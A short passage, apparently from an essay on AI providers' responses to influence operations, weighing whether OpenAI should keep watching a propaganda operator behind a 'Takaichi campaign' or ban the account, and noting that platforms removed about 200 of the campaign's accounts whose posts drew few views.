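The more serious drawback is that a provider can no longer watch an operator who leaves. OpenAI would have missed the Takaichi campaign's launch if the user hadn't come back. But letting a known operator keep using the model to gather evidence would mean writing more of the propaganda. A provider can save the evidence it already has, pass the names of the social media accounts to the platforms, and then close the operator's account.

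Platforms can act no matter which model wrote the text. By the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts within days. The posts that OpenAI could still find had few views. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108, and no YouTube video had more than four.
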